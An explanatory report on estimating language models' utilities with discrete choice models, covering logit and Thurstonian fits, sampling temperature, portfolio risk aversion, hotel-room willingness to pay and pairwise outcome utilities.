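# Inferring utility functions from language model choices with discrete choice models

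## Preferences, utility and models of random choice

Discrete choice models are statistical models that estimate how much a chooser values each option from the choices it makes. Economists built them to study people's decisions, such as whether to drive to work or take the bus. Researchers now fit the same models to the answers of large language models. They repeatedly ask a language model to choose between outcomes, then estimate a number for each outcome, called its utility.

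Some researchers interpret the utilities as the system's values. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, concluded from such estimates that "value systems have already emerged in AIs". Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, studied choices between investments and were more cautious. They concluded that the preferences are measurable but shift with the way a question presents the options.

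In one of Buchanan and Foster's questions, roughly paraphrased, a model chooses between two portfolios. Portfolio A has an expected return of 5% and a standard deviation (a measure of how widely the return varies) of 10%, while portfolio B has an expected return of 12% and a standard deviation of 20%. The model must reply with only "A" or "B", a format economists call a forced choice. Mazeika and colleagues used it for outcomes as different as receiving a pet parrot and AIs gaining the legal right to own property.

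Suppose a researcher asks a model the portfolio question twenty times, and it chooses A fourteen times and B six times. Both answers are reasonable, since a cautious investor has reason to choose A and a bolder one has reason to choose B. What utility function, if any, would explain this split?

### Preference and utility

A preference relation records how a chooser compares outcomes. Given two outcomes A and B, the chooser may strictly prefer A (written A ≻ B), strictly prefer B, or be indifferent (A ∼ B). The relation is complete if one of these holds for every pair. It is transitive if a chooser who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Mazeika and colleagues call preferences with both properties coherent. Preferences that are coherent in this sense can still be foolish or cruel, and they can change when someone rewords the question.

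The usual argument for transitivity is the money pump. In the version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006), a stamp collector prefers stamp A to B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay ten cents to swap a stamp for one she prefers. A dealer can keep selling her the same three swaps until her money runs out. The argument assumes that she keeps paying no matter how much she has already spent. Transitivity can also fail innocently, when people can't tell close options apart. If a thousand cups of coffee each have one more grain of sugar than the last, nobody can taste the difference between neighbouring cups, so a drinker may be indifferent at every step and still clearly prefer the first cup to the last.

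For a finite list of outcomes, completeness and transitivity guarantee that a utility function exists, which assigns A a higher number than B exactly when the chooser prefers A. This function is only ordinal, so the sizes of the gaps between utilities have no meaning, and utilities of 3, 2 and 1 describe the same ranking as 1,000, 2 and 1. A cardinal utility function carries more information. On an interval scale, the gaps can be compared, as with calendar years, where the step from 1990 to 2000 equals the step from 2000 to 2010 even though the year zero is arbitrary. Saying that one outcome is worth twice as much as another requires a ratio scale, which also has a natural zero.

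A ranking of options is not enough to determine cardinal utilities. Frank Ramsey, and later John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, addressed this by using choices between lotteries. If a chooser is indifferent between B for certain and a coin toss between A and C, then the utility of B is halfway between those of A and C. Cardinal utilities can also be inferred from choice frequencies. If a chooser picks one option fourteen times and the other six, a preference relation cannot represent the split, but a model of random choice uses it to measure how far apart the two options are in utility.

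### Tokens, scores and temperature

A language model produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. For each new token, the model uses the text so far to compute a raw number for every token in its vocabulary. Machine-learning papers call these numbers logits, but this report calls them scores to avoid confusion with the logit model in econometrics.

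A separate step, the sampler, turns scores into a choice. It divides every score by a setting called the temperature, takes the exponential of each result, and divides each exponential by their sum so that the numbers add up to one. Then it draws a token at random with those probabilities.

In a forced choice, the relative probability of answering "A" or "B" depends on the gap between their scores divided by the temperature. If A's score is 0.85 higher and the temperature is 1, A gets 70% of the probability that falls on the two labels, or about fourteen answers in twenty. With the same scores, halving the temperature doubles the effective gap and raises A's share to about 85%, or seventeen in twenty. As the temperature approaches zero with the scores still unchanged, all twenty answers become A.

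### The random utility model

Econometricians connect utilities to frequencies by splitting each option's utility into two parts:

U = V + ε

Here V is the fixed part of utility, ε is a random error, and the chooser takes the option with the highest total. V can be a free number for each outcome, as in Mazeika and colleagues' work, or a formula in the option's attributes, such as return and risk in Buchanan and Foster's. With two options, the chooser takes A whenever the utility gap, V(A) − V(B), is larger than the difference in errors, ε(B) − ε(A). The probability of choosing A is therefore the probability that the difference in errors is smaller than the utility gap, and its formula depends on the distribution assumed for the errors.

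The psychologist Louis Thurstone, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), worked with the normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. His starting point was that a single observer who compares the same two handwriting specimens on different days gives different verdicts. Thurstone put this down to impressions that fluctuate around a typical value, more widely for an ambiguous specimen than for a clear one. He allowed no "equal" verdicts, so his observers faced forced choices too. If the utilities of A and B are independent and normal with means μ(A) and μ(B) and variances σ²(A) and σ²(B), then

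P(A over B) = Φ( (μ(A) − μ(B)) / √(σ²(A) + σ²(B)) )

where Φ gives the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below a value. This is the Thurstonian model that Mazeika and colleagues fit to language models. To apply it to the portfolio question, give both options a standard deviation of 1. A share of 70% lies 0.524 standard deviations above the midpoint, and multiplying by √2, as Thurstone's simplest case prescribes, gives a utility gap of 0.74.

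Thurstone called the psychological scale "at best an artificial construct", spaced so that the fluctuations are normally distributed. But he thought it could be tested, because positions calculated from comparisons with one specimen should agree with those calculated from comparisons with another.

The logit model replaces the normal errors with independent draws from a Gumbel distribution, a skewed bell shape with a longer tail on the right. The difference between two such draws has a simple form, and the probability becomes

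P(A over B) = exp(λV(A)) / ( exp(λV(A)) + exp(λV(B)) )

The scale factor λ converts utility differences into choice probabilities, and it shrinks as the spread of the errors grows. With λ set to 1, the utility difference is the natural logarithm of the odds, so odds of fourteen to six give a difference of ln(14/6) = 0.85. The psychologist Duncan Luce proposed choice probabilities of this ratio form in 1959 as a theory of individual behaviour. In 1974 the economist Daniel McFadden derived the formula from a population in which each person maximises their own utility.

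The two answers, 0.74 and 0.85, are in different units because a standard Gumbel error has a standard deviation of about 1.28 rather than 1, so they do not contradict each other. The formulas differ in more than units when choices are nearly certain. As the share rises from 70% to 99%, the Thurstonian gap grows a little over fourfold, from 0.74 to 3.29, while the logit gap grows more than fivefold, from 0.85 to 4.60. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger language models tend to answer more decisively, so many of their choices fall in the region where the assumed error distribution affects the estimate most. If all twenty answers out of twenty favor the same option, neither formula gives a finite gap. Small samples also make estimates in the middle of the range imprecise. A share of 70% from twenty independent answers has a standard error of about ten percentage points.

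Two further properties matter when three or more options are offered. Under independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), the odds of choosing one option over another stay the same when other options join or leave the list. Regularity, a weaker condition that *The Luce Model, Regularity, and Choice Overload* (2025) discusses alongside the logit rule, means that adding an option never raises the probability of choosing an existing one. The logit model implies both. A Thurstonian model generally violates IIA but still satisfies regularity as long as a new option does not change the utilities of the existing ones, because the new option can then only take choices away from them.

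### Where the randomness comes from

In McFadden's account, each person chooses deterministically, and the random part of utility represents what the analyst doesn't know about the person and the options. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, in *The Scientific Contributions of James Heckman and Daniel McFadden* (2000), contrasts this view with that of psychologists, who held that individual choice is itself probabilistic. For example, two commuters with the same income and the same walk to the bus stop may choose differently because one likes to read on the way and the other has a child to drop off. The survey records neither fact, so both become part of the error term.

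Differences in taste can also make choices look random across a population. In *The Path to Discrete-Choice Models* (2002), McFadden recalls noticing in the 1960s that when tastes vary, self-interest leads people to choose different options, with a tipping point that depends on costs and other attributes. A 70% share for the car can then mean that 70 commuters in 100 always drive and the other 30 never do. A mixed logit models this variation explicitly by averaging logit models over a distribution of preference weights. Individuals also vary in their own choices, and *Measuring Stochastic Rationality* (2023) lists several explanations from the literature, including imperfect attention, mistakes and a preference for randomness.

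Little of this carries over to a language model that answers the same prompt twenty times. A single model makes every choice, and it computes the same scores each time, apart from small numerical differences between runs. The split between A and B comes from the sampler, which adds randomness after the model has computed the scores, in an amount the user sets through the temperature. Buchanan and Foster show that sampling at a given temperature is mathematically a logit model, and they describe the random part as "only the decoding noise". With open-weight models, whose internal numbers anyone can inspect, they skip the twenty draws and read the score gap directly, which is impossible with human choosers.

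The experiment's design also adds variation. Mazeika and colleagues show the model each pair in both orders and pool the answers, so their choice shares combine the sampler's draws with any effect of order. Choices can also vary when a model writes out its reasoning before it answers, because a different word drawn early on can change the scores for the final label. A 70% choice share can therefore reflect a modest score gap under one fixed prompt, or firm but conflicting answers under several prompts. A fitted error term absorbs the variation in either case, but the share measures how close the two options are only in the first.

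### Three claims about a fitted utility function

Researchers who fit a utility function to a language model's answers may be making any of three claims, and published work often shifts between them.

The weakest claim is that the function fits the choices. A single pair barely tests this, since any split short of unanimity corresponds to some utility gap. A third option makes the claim testable. If A beats B 70% of the time and B beats C 70% of the time, the logit model adds the two gaps of 0.85 and predicts that A beats C about 85% of the time. An observed share of 60% would count against the model, even though the ranking would still be transitive. The comparisons must also come from separate questions. Within one prompt every label has a single score, so the ranking is transitive by construction, as Buchanan and Foster point out. Mazeika and colleagues used separate questions and estimated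 the chance of a cycle among three outcomes at below 1% for the largest models, which is solid evidence of an ordering within their question format.

The evidence is mixed on the stronger claim that the same function still fits when the wording, the order or the menu changes. The models in Buchanan and Foster's study ranked portfolios consistently, but moving an option to another place in the list could change its estimated value, and adding a third portfolio worse than both of the others could change the gap between the original two. Because the rankings were more stable than the sizes of the differences, the estimates are better supported as ordinal utilities than as cardinal ones. *LLM Consumer Behavior Theory* (Reusens, Goethals and Martens, 2026) applies the split into V and ε to models that shop on a user's behalf. It likewise reports from earlier studies that signs of economic rationality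 are highly sensitive to changes in the prompt.

The most ambitious claim is that the utility function guides behaviour beyond the choices used to estimate it. On this view, a model that picks the cautious portfolio in a questionnaire would also invest cautiously when it manages an account. Mazeika and colleagues describe the utilities as a framework that guides models' actions. Buchanan and Foster write that their own estimates "need not summarize behavior outside" the class of risky allocations they tested.

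Philosophers have long debated a version of this question about people. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some take preferences to be mental states that help cause choices, while others take them to be summaries of choice patterns. Some in the first group deny that machines have preferences in their sense, but grant that a machine's behaviour may be describable in the same terms. The philosopher Don Ross tries to get past this dispute by counting revealed preferences as real if they improve our explanations and predictions of behaviour. By that standard, the third claim requires successful predictions in new settings, but not a theory of what goes on inside a language model.

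McFadden put his own models to such a test in the 1970s. Before the BART rail system opened in the San Francisco area, his team used surveys of commuters to forecast that it would carry 6.3% of trips to work. The official forecast was about 15%, and the actual share in 1975 was 6.2%. McFadden said his team's forecast was to some extent right for the wrong reasons, because the model had overestimated both how far people would walk to public transport and how many would keep taking the bus. Some of the model's weights were therefore wrong even though its forecast was accurate.

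## Treating a model's output probabilities as a logit choice model

When McFadden fitted a logit model to commuters' choices, he had to assume that the errors followed a Gumbel distribution, because nobody can observe the random part of a person's utility. This assumption is unnecessary for a language model that answers in a single token. Buchanan and Foster prove that its sampler already follows the logit formula, with the token scores as fixed utilities and the temperature as the scale of the Gumbel errors. Economists can therefore apply fifty years of work on logit models to language models' answers. The proof does not show whether these utilities describe preferences over outcomes.

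### Why sampling is a logit model

Write u(i) for the score of token i and τ for the temperature. The sampler picks token i with probability

P(i) = exp(u(i)/τ) / Σ exp(u(j)/τ)

where the sum runs over every token j in the vocabulary. Now imagine a different procedure. It draws an independent standard Gumbel error ε for each token, multiplies the error by τ, adds it to the token's score and outputs the token with the highest total:

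U(i) = u(i) + τε(i)

The proposition is that both procedures choose every token with the same probability.

The proof starts from the fact that a standard Gumbel draw falls below x with probability exp(−exp(−x)). Suppose token i's own draw is e. Token i then beats token j if j's draw is below e + (u(i) − u(j))/τ. Because the draws are independent, the chance that i beats every rival is the product of these probabilities. The last step is to average that product over all the values e could take, weighted by how likely each one is. Substituting t = exp(−e) turns the average into a simple integral:

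P(i) = ∫ exp(−Kt) dt = 1/K, with t running from 0 to infinity and K = Σ exp((u(j) − u(i))/τ)

Multiplying the top and bottom of 1/K by exp(u(i)/τ) gives the sampler's formula.

The result holds only if the sampler keeps the whole vocabulary. Many users turn on top-p sampling, which discards unlikely tokens before the draw and so gives them a probability of exactly zero. No finite score can produce a zero probability, so Buchanan and Foster switch top-p off. They also add up the probabilities of tokens that mean the same label, such as "A" with and without a leading space. Some probability still falls on tokens that are not labels (about a quarter for Llama 3.1 70B), but ignoring them does not change the ratio between the probabilities of "A" and "B".

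### What the equivalence does not show

Any set of positive probabilities can be written in logit form. If each option's utility is defined as the temperature times the logarithm of its probability, the logit formula returns the original probabilities. The same method would assign utilities to the six faces of a loaded die. It would also perfectly fit a language model that ignored the portfolios and split its answers 70:30 between "A" and "B" in every prompt, with a utility gap of 0.85. Within one prompt, therefore, no pattern of answers could contradict the logit model.

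Gumbel errors are also only one way to describe the sampler. A real sampler can choose using a single random number between zero and one, and for two options a Thurstonian model fits the same probabilities equally well.

An earlier slide presentation, Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *Do LLMs Have a Utility Function?*, calls the result "a formal equivalence, not a metaphor" and describes scores as a cardinal utility index over tokens. That is correct, but a token is a label in a particular prompt, and few people care how much a model values the letter A. To get from letters to portfolios, the paper adds an assumption:

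u(i) = κV(i) + ζ

Here V(i) is the utility of the portfolio that label i stands for, κ is the scale that converts utility into score units, and ζ is a shift that affects every score in the prompt equally. The shift cancels when a researcher subtracts one score from another in the same prompt. But if one outcome scores 20 in one prompt and another scores 15 in a different prompt, the researcher can't tell from those scores which outcome the model values more, because the shifts may differ. The assumption also requires κ to be the same in every prompt and V to depend only on the portfolio.

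These requirements may not hold. Most of the models in the study strongly favoured one label even when both labels described the same portfolio, so part of the score gap came from the label. Buchanan and Foster acknowledge that the conditions for a stable preference are "not mechanical consequences of the architecture", and they test them by comparing prompts. The test is informative because a formula with very few free parameters must fit hundreds of score gaps at once.

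### Estimating utilities from scores or from answers

For portfolios, Buchanan and Foster use the formula

V = μ − βR, where R = σ² + μ²

Here μ is the expected return, σ is the standard deviation, and R is the second moment, the average of the squared return. The expression is the expected value of a quadratic utility function, x − βx², where x is the return. If β is positive, the chooser is risk averse and gives up some expected return to avoid risk. If β is zero, only the expected return matters, and if β is negative, the chooser likes risk.

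The formula is linear in β so that the utility gap between two gambles always moves in one direction as β rises. The economists Jose Apesteguia and Miguel Ballester showed in 2018 that with some standard utility functions, the gap can instead shrink towards zero as risk aversion rises, which pushes the logit model's predicted choice back towards 50:50. The same choice share can then fit both a moderately cautious chooser and an extremely cautious one.

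When the scores are visible, as they are for open-weight models, a linear regression is enough. For each menu (the pair of options in one prompt), the researcher computes the gap between the scores of "A" and "B" and fits

u(A) − u(B) = α + κΔμ − κβΔR + η

where Δμ and ΔR are the differences between the two portfolios, α is any constant advantage of the label "A", and η is the part the formula misses. The slope on Δμ gives κ. Dividing the slope on ΔR by the slope on Δμ and changing the sign gives β. Buchanan and Foster show each menu in both orders and take half the difference between the two gaps, which cancels α. The temperature never enters, and one pass through the model per prompt is enough. The error η therefore contains no sampling noise and shows only how far the quadratic formula is from the model's actual scores.

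When the scores are hidden, the researcher has to ask the same question many times and count the answers. The logit model predicts

P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−κ(Δμ − βΔR)/τ))

If a model answers "A" Y times out of n on a menu, that menu adds Y ln P(A) + (n − Y) ln(1 − P(A)) to the log-likelihood. Maximum likelihood estimation finds the parameters that make the total across menus as high as possible. The researcher can estimate only the ratio κ/τ from the answers, so recovering κ requires knowing the temperature τ. Estimating β doesn't require τ, because κ/τ multiplies both slopes and cancels out of their ratio.

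Answers are most informative when the model is nearly indifferent between the options. The information in one answer is proportional to P(1 − P), which is 0.25 at a 50:50 split and about 0.01 when the model picks one option 99% of the time. A menu with a 99% favorite therefore costs as much to run as an evenly split one but provides about a twenty-fifth of the information.

Maximum likelihood also works without a formula for V. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) offered 20 models a choice between two tasks and then made each model start the one it chose. They fitted a Bradley-Terry model, which is a logit model for pairs that estimates a separate utility for each option, and included a constant for position bias. They also penalised large utilities, which keeps the estimates finite when a model always picks the same task. The most and least preferred types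 of question were typically more than 600 points apart on the Elo scale used to rate chess players. A 600-point gap corresponds to choosing the preferred type about 97% of the time.

### Using token probabilities in place of answers

Repeated sampling is wasteful if a model's provider reports its token probabilities. In *From Model Choice to Model Belief*, Sun and Zhang (2026) propose recording these probabilities, which they call "model belief", instead of the final answer. They use the term without taking a position on whether language models have beliefs.

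Their method also works when a model writes a few words before choosing. When GPT-4o chooses between Pampers and Huggies nappies, it may open with "I would choose" or "Based on the information provided", so the brand name appears at different places. Sun and Zhang find the first token that settles the choice, read the probabilities of the options at that point, and rescale them to add up to one.

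Suppose the model's opening words lead it to pick Pampers with probability 0.9 in half of the runs and 0.5 in the other half. Over many runs, the model picks Pampers 70% of the time, which is also the average of the recorded probabilities. The two match in general because each recorded probability is the chance of picking Pampers given the opening words, and averaging over all openings gives the overall chance.

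The two averages have the same target, but the recorded probabilities vary less from run to run. If p is the recorded probability,

variance of the answers = variance of p + average of p(1 − p)

In the example this is 0.21 = 0.04 + 0.17, so a researcher who counts answers needs about five times as many runs as one who records p to get the same precision. In a one-token forced choice there are no opening words, so p is the same in every run and a single query is enough. When the earlier text already settles the answer, p is close to zero or one in each run, and recording it saves almost no runs. This may limit the method's value for models that reason at length. Sun and Zhang add that such models often hide their reasoning or weigh the options in ways that make the decisive token hard to find.

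They tested the method by fixing the price of Huggies at 30 cents and varying the price of Pampers from 25 to 40 cents, with 1,000 runs at each of the 16 prices. They then fitted a logit model to small random samples of the runs. To get within 10% of the full-sample price sensitivity with 95% confidence, they needed 5 runs per price using the model's probabilities and 93 using its answers. To get within 5%, they needed 16 and 383. Using answers therefore took about 19 and 24 times as many runs, which the paper summarises as up to 20 times. With the newer GPT-5.2, it took only about 6 times as many.

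This test used GPT-4o's own behaviour over many runs as the benchmark, so the result concerns efficiency. If a label's position produces a 70% share, recording probabilities measures that distorted share more precisely without correcting it. The method also requires a temperature of 1 and no top-p cutoff, since otherwise the sampler does not draw in proportion to the recorded probabilities. Asking the model to state its probabilities does not work as a substitute, because the stated numbers gave a markedly different demand curve from the one its choices implied.

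Access to token probabilities varies between companies and is not always clear. Buchanan and Foster report that OpenAI's interface does not expose them, and they queried GPT-4o 20 times per menu. Sun and Zhang obtained them through the same interface from a slightly later version of GPT-4o, so some of Buchanan and Foster's sampling may have been unnecessary.

### Risk aversion in portfolio choices

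Buchanan and Foster built their menus from a grid of 170 portfolios, with expected returns from 2% to 18% in steps of one point and standard deviations from 10% to 55% in steps of five. The grid allows 14,365 pairs. To estimate β, they removed pairs in which one portfolio had a higher return and a lower risk, because such pairs do not test the trade-off between risk and return. An algorithm then selected the pairs that would estimate the two slopes most precisely. They gave the seven open-weight models 680 menus and the five proprietary models 400, presenting each menu in both orders. All twelve models were available in June 2026, and none reasoned before answering in the main experiment.

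Every model had a positive β. The estimates ranged from 0.0031 for Qwen 3 8B to 0.0114 for Ministral 3 8B, with returns measured in percent. If a portfolio with a 10% expected return had its standard deviation raised from 30% to 35%, its expected return would have to rise to about 11.1% to make up for the extra risk under Qwen's estimate, and to about 15.2% under Ministral's.

The portfolio question from the start of this report can be worked by hand. Portfolio A returns 5% with a standard deviation of 10%, so its second moment is 10² + 5² = 125. Portfolio B returns 12% with a standard deviation of 20%, so its second moment is 20² + 12² = 544. With Ministral's β,

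V(A) = 5 − 0.0114 × 125 = 3.6

V(B) = 12 − 0.0114 × 544 = 5.8

Portfolio B's utility is 2.2 higher than A's. Ministral's scale is 0.098, so the predicted score gap is about 0.22, and the model should choose B about 55% of the time at a temperature of 1. The two portfolios have equal utility when β = 7/419, or 0.0167. All twelve estimates are below this, so B has the higher utility under every fitted function. A chooser that took A fourteen times out of twenty would be more cautious than any of these models.

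On other menus, the models should favour different options. If A returns 8% with a standard deviation of 20% and B returns 14% with a standard deviation of 35%, the break-even β is 0.0063. The four models with a higher β should lean towards A, and the other eight towards B. The fitted values imply that Ministral would choose A about 62% of the time and Qwen 3 8B about 28%, so two investors who delegated this decision to different models could end up with quite different portfolios.

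For the open-weight models, the quadratic formula explained 89% to 98% of the variation in score gaps on the selected menus, but only 48% to 71% on menus drawn at random from the same grid. Switching to the random menus changed the estimates of β by no more than about an eighth, but raised the slope on expected return by as much as 47%. If the formula were exactly right, both sets of menus would give the same slopes apart from small errors. The formula therefore seems to capture the trade-off between risk and return better than it captures the size of the score gaps.

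The differences between models are less certain than the sign of β. When Buchanan and Foster rewrote the question in a more compact layout, Ministral's β fell from 0.0114 to 0.0043 and Llama 3.1 8B's fell from 0.0091 to 0.0002, which is barely distinguishable from zero. These two models had the highest estimates under the original wording. In a separate check on four models, letting them reason before answering lowered β for two and raised it for the other two.

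### Risk attitudes in newer models

Most of these models are now well behind the frontier. In *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) tested newer ones in November, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Kimi K3. They offered each model a choice between a sure amount and a gamble, and varied the sure amount to find where the model switched. The sure amount at that point is the certainty equivalent, which the model treats as being as good as the gamble. They did not estimate β.

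In one version, the gamble paid 20 game tokens or nothing with equal chances, for an expected value of 10. Because the sure amounts came in whole steps, a certainty equivalent of about 9.5 counted as risk neutral. Successive full-size OpenAI models moved closer to this value, with GPT-4.1 at 7.57, GPT-5.1 at 9.29 and GPT-5.6 at 9.49. Claude Sonnet 5 scored 9.50 when choosing for itself. Claude Opus 5 was a little more cautious at 9.10, and its score fell to 7.98 when it chose for a person.

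Mikaelson and colleagues suggest that newer models have become more neutral because they calculate expected values and choose the option with the higher one. Older models in their tests also moved towards neutrality when the format made this calculation easier, for example by letting them reason first. A model that applied the same rule to the portfolio menus would have a β of zero. Its κ would have no finite maximum likelihood estimate, because a logit model can only reproduce perfectly predictable choices with an infinitely large scale. The switching point would still be easy to find.

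The models do not follow this rule in all of their choices, however. When the gambles were in dollars and the expected value rose from $10 to $10 million, GPT-5.6 Sol went from risk neutral to giving up about 8% of the expected value for certainty, and Claude Sonnet 5 went from giving up 10% to giving up 24%. Qwen 3 8B was risk averse in the portfolio study but stayed within 4% of risk neutrality at every stake in these gambles. The finding that all models are risk averse is therefore best read as applying to mid-2026 models that answer portfolio questions without reasoning. Certainty equivalents are also ambiguous, since a chooser may prefer the sure amount because it dislikes risk or because it has little use for more money, and Mikaelson and colleagues did not try to separate the two.

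### Willingness to pay for a hotel room

Logit models can also estimate the monetary value of several features at once. In *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?*, Reusens, Goethals and colleagues (2026) asked language models to choose hotel rooms for a user who relies on the model for every decision. The rooms varied in view, floor, access to the hotel club, minibar, guest smartphone, cancellation policy and price. The researchers randomly paired the 480 possible rooms into 240 dilemmas, and the models answered "A" or "B" at temperature zero.

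The sampler adds no randomness at that temperature, so the error term means something different than it does in the portfolio study. It stands for whatever makes the model's choices depart from a weighted sum of the features, such as a view that matters more on a high floor. This is close to McFadden's original account, in which the error represents what the analyst leaves out.

The willingness to pay for a feature is its coefficient divided by the price coefficient, ignoring the minus sign. The scale cancels, as it does for β. For GPT-4o, the coefficients were 3.72 for club access and −3.12 for price, both per standard deviation. One standard deviation is 0.5 for club access, which is either present or absent, and about HK$566 for price. The willingness to pay for club access is therefore (3.72/0.5) / (3.12/566), or about HK$1,350 a night.

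The table gives the estimates in Hong Kong dollars per night, next to those from a 2015 study of people's choices about rooms at a Hong Kong hotel.

| Feature | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-4o | Gemini 3.1 Pro | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harbour view | 511 | 116 | 264 | 771 |
| One floor higher | 8 | 11 | 11 | 22 |
| Club access | 1,874 | 1,349 | 849 | 437 |
| Wine and beer in minibar | 325 | 304 | 165 | 226 |
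| Guest smartphone | 1,287 | 377 | 128 | 164 |
| Free cancellation | 1,616 | 712 | 439 | 122 |

All three models valued the view less than people did and valued club access and free cancellation more. Reusens and colleagues use the human figures as a point of reference, not as correct answers. Part of the difference comes from the prompt, which described the club at length, mentioning breakfast and evening cocktails. Cutting that description roughly halved the value of club access for all three models. A longer description of the view doubled the view's value for Gemini and more than quadrupled it for the other two.

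It is also unclear whose preferences the estimates describe, because the models were choosing for someone else. When the prompt said that the user was a student travelling on a tight budget, Gemini took the cheaper room every time, and the researchers could not fit a logit model. Gemini's choices look more like following an instruction than a change in what the model values.

The researchers also tried Llama 3.2 3B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and a version of Claude Haiku, but left them out of the results because of three recurring problems. The logit model explained little of their behaviour, they tended to pick the first option regardless of what it was, and some estimates implied that they preferred higher prices. Reusens and colleagues argue that willingness to pay would be uninformative in such cases. This is reasonable, because a price for a feature makes no sense if the chooser ignores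 price or likes paying more.

But the exclusions weaken the paper's broader conclusion. Its first hypothesis is that the choices of state-of-the-art models fit a standard choice model and give interpretable values. If researchers keep only the models with interpretable values, those models will necessarily support the hypothesis. Of the seven models they tried, three gave interpretable values. These were the largest open model in the set and two leading proprietary ones, so the results still suggest that more capable models behave more consistently, though seven models is a small sample.

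Dropping models that seem to prefer higher prices is the most questionable step, because such a preference could count against the theory. Gemini, which the researchers kept, also had a positive price coefficient when the prompt described a business traveller whose company paid for everything and who had chosen the expensive room three times before. The researchers did not report values for that condition and called it a breakdown of the method, but Gemini may have inferred that this user wanted the most expensive room.

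The models that kept picking the first option may have had measurable preferences too. Llama 3.1 8B, one of the four models left out, gave usable estimates in the portfolio study. Its scores responded so weakly to the portfolios that the label "A" had an advantage worth about 4.5 percentage points of expected return. At a temperature of zero, such a model answers "A" whenever the options differ by less than that, so its answers reveal little about its preferences. Buchanan and Foster could still recover a consistent trade-off between risk and return by reading the scores with the portfolios in both orders.

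## Fitting one utility number to each outcome

A formula with a few weights can give the utility of any portfolio or hotel room, because a few attributes are enough to describe each one. Outcomes as different as a kayak, a carbon tax and an asteroid strike can't be described by one short list of attributes, so Mazeika and colleagues gave each outcome its own utility. They estimated 500 utilities at once from a model's choices between pairs of outcomes. They published this method in February 2025 and used it to support their claim that value systems have emerged in AIs. They also used it to find that GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life.

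### From paired answers to utilities

The 500 outcomes are short sentences. Some describe things that happen to the model, such as receiving a kayak or becoming a fry cook at McDonald's. Others describe events in the world, such as a ten per cent fall in global poverty. A forced-choice prompt presents two outcomes as observations about the state of the world and asks the model which implied state it would prefer.

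The model answers each prompt ten times at a temperature of 1 and ten more times with the options swapped. If it chooses the kayak nine times when the kayak is listed first and five times when the kayak is listed second, the recorded share is fourteen out of twenty, or 70%.

There are 124,750 possible pairs, and asking about all of them would take about 2.5 million answers per model. Mazeika and colleagues instead used 8,965 pairs, about 7% of the total, and let earlier answers guide the choice of later pairs:

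1. Pair every outcome with two others at random, collect the answers and fit a first set of utilities.
2. Among the pairs not yet asked about, look for those whose estimated utilities are close together (the lowest 10% of gaps) and whose outcomes have appeared in few comparisons (the lowest 20%).
3. Ask about 500 of these pairs, fit all the utilities again and return to step 2.

This saves questions, as a good sorting method does, because once the estimates put $500,000 far above $10, another question about that pair would teach the researcher very little.

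The fitted model is Thurstonian, so each outcome has a mean and a variance, for 1,000 numbers in all. With current estimates of 0.4 for the kayak's mean, 0 for a horse's mean, and 1 for both variances, the predicted share for the kayak is Φ(0.4/√2), or 61%. If the observed share is 70%, the fitting program can move the two means further apart or shrink a variance. But each outcome appears in about 36 comparisons, so a change that improves one prediction may worsen others. The program searches for the means and variances whose predictions best match the observed shares overall.

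To test the fitted utilities, the researchers asked the model about more pairs, drawn at random and left out of the fitting. A prediction counts as correct if the outcome with the higher fitted utility is also the one the model chose more often, so a pair that split eleven to nine counts the same as one that split twenty to zero. Accuracy therefore measures how well the utilities rank the outcomes, but not whether the distances between them are right.

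### How coherent the answers were

For GPT-4o, the fitted utilities predicted 92.0% of the held-out pairs. As a comparison, Mazeika and colleagues fitted the same kind of model to a program that answered "A" or "B" at random, and the accuracy was 50.3%. GPT-4o was also far more decisive. On an average pair it gave 90.3% of its answers to the favoured outcome, against 58.7% for the random program. (The random figure is above 50% because twenty coin tosses seldom split exactly evenly.)

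Accuracy was higher in more capable models, with a correlation of 0.76 between accuracy and the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects. Preference cycles among three outcomes were also rarer in models with higher MMLU scores, partly because more capable models give more decisive answers.

The trend in cycle rates is clearer than the exact values. The paper puts the rates below 1% for the largest models, but it also reports a log cycle rate of −1.61 for GPT-4o, which is about 2.5% on its graph's base-10 scale. On the same scale, the random program forms cycles 33% of the time, although fair coin tosses should give 25%, since two of the eight possible results for three pairs are cycles. These discrepancies are too small to explain the fall from the random program to GPT-4o, but they make "below 1%" unreliable as a precise measurement.

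The study's main text lists 18 open-weight and 5 proprietary models, but its appendix lists 33. Even the newest, which include GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok 2 and Llama 3.3 70B, date from 2024 and are now far behind the frontier.

Mazeika and colleagues also looked for utilities in the models' internal activations. They gave a model one outcome at a time and trained a linear probe, which is a weighted sum of the activations, to predict the outcome's utility. The probe predicted choices little better than chance for Llama 3.2 1B, but nearly as accurately as the directly fitted utilities for Llama 3.3 70B. The larger model's activations for a single outcome therefore contain information about whether the model will prefer that outcome to others. This does not show that the model uses the information when it chooses, because a probe can pick up anything that correlates with the choices.

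### How little three options can rule out

The general random utility model, which assumes nothing about the shape of the error distribution, is hard to refute with paired choices. A chooser fits this model if, before every choice, it draws a complete ranking of the options at random from a fixed distribution and takes whichever of the two options ranks higher. With three options a, b and c, there are six possible rankings.

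For each ranking, count how many of these statements are true: a beats b, b beats c, c beats a. The ranking a, b, c makes the first two true, so its count is two. The ranking c, b, a makes only the last one true. No ranking can make all three true, because that would be a cycle, and no ranking can make all three false, because that would be the same cycle in reverse. The count is therefore always one or two, and its average over all the draws must lie between those numbers:

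1 ≤ P(a over b) + P(b over c) + P(c over a) ≤ 2

Conversely, any three choice shares that satisfy this condition can come from some mixture of the six rankings. If the three shares are plotted as a point in a unit cube, the condition cuts off two opposite corners, each with a sixth of the volume, so two thirds of all possible results satisfy it.

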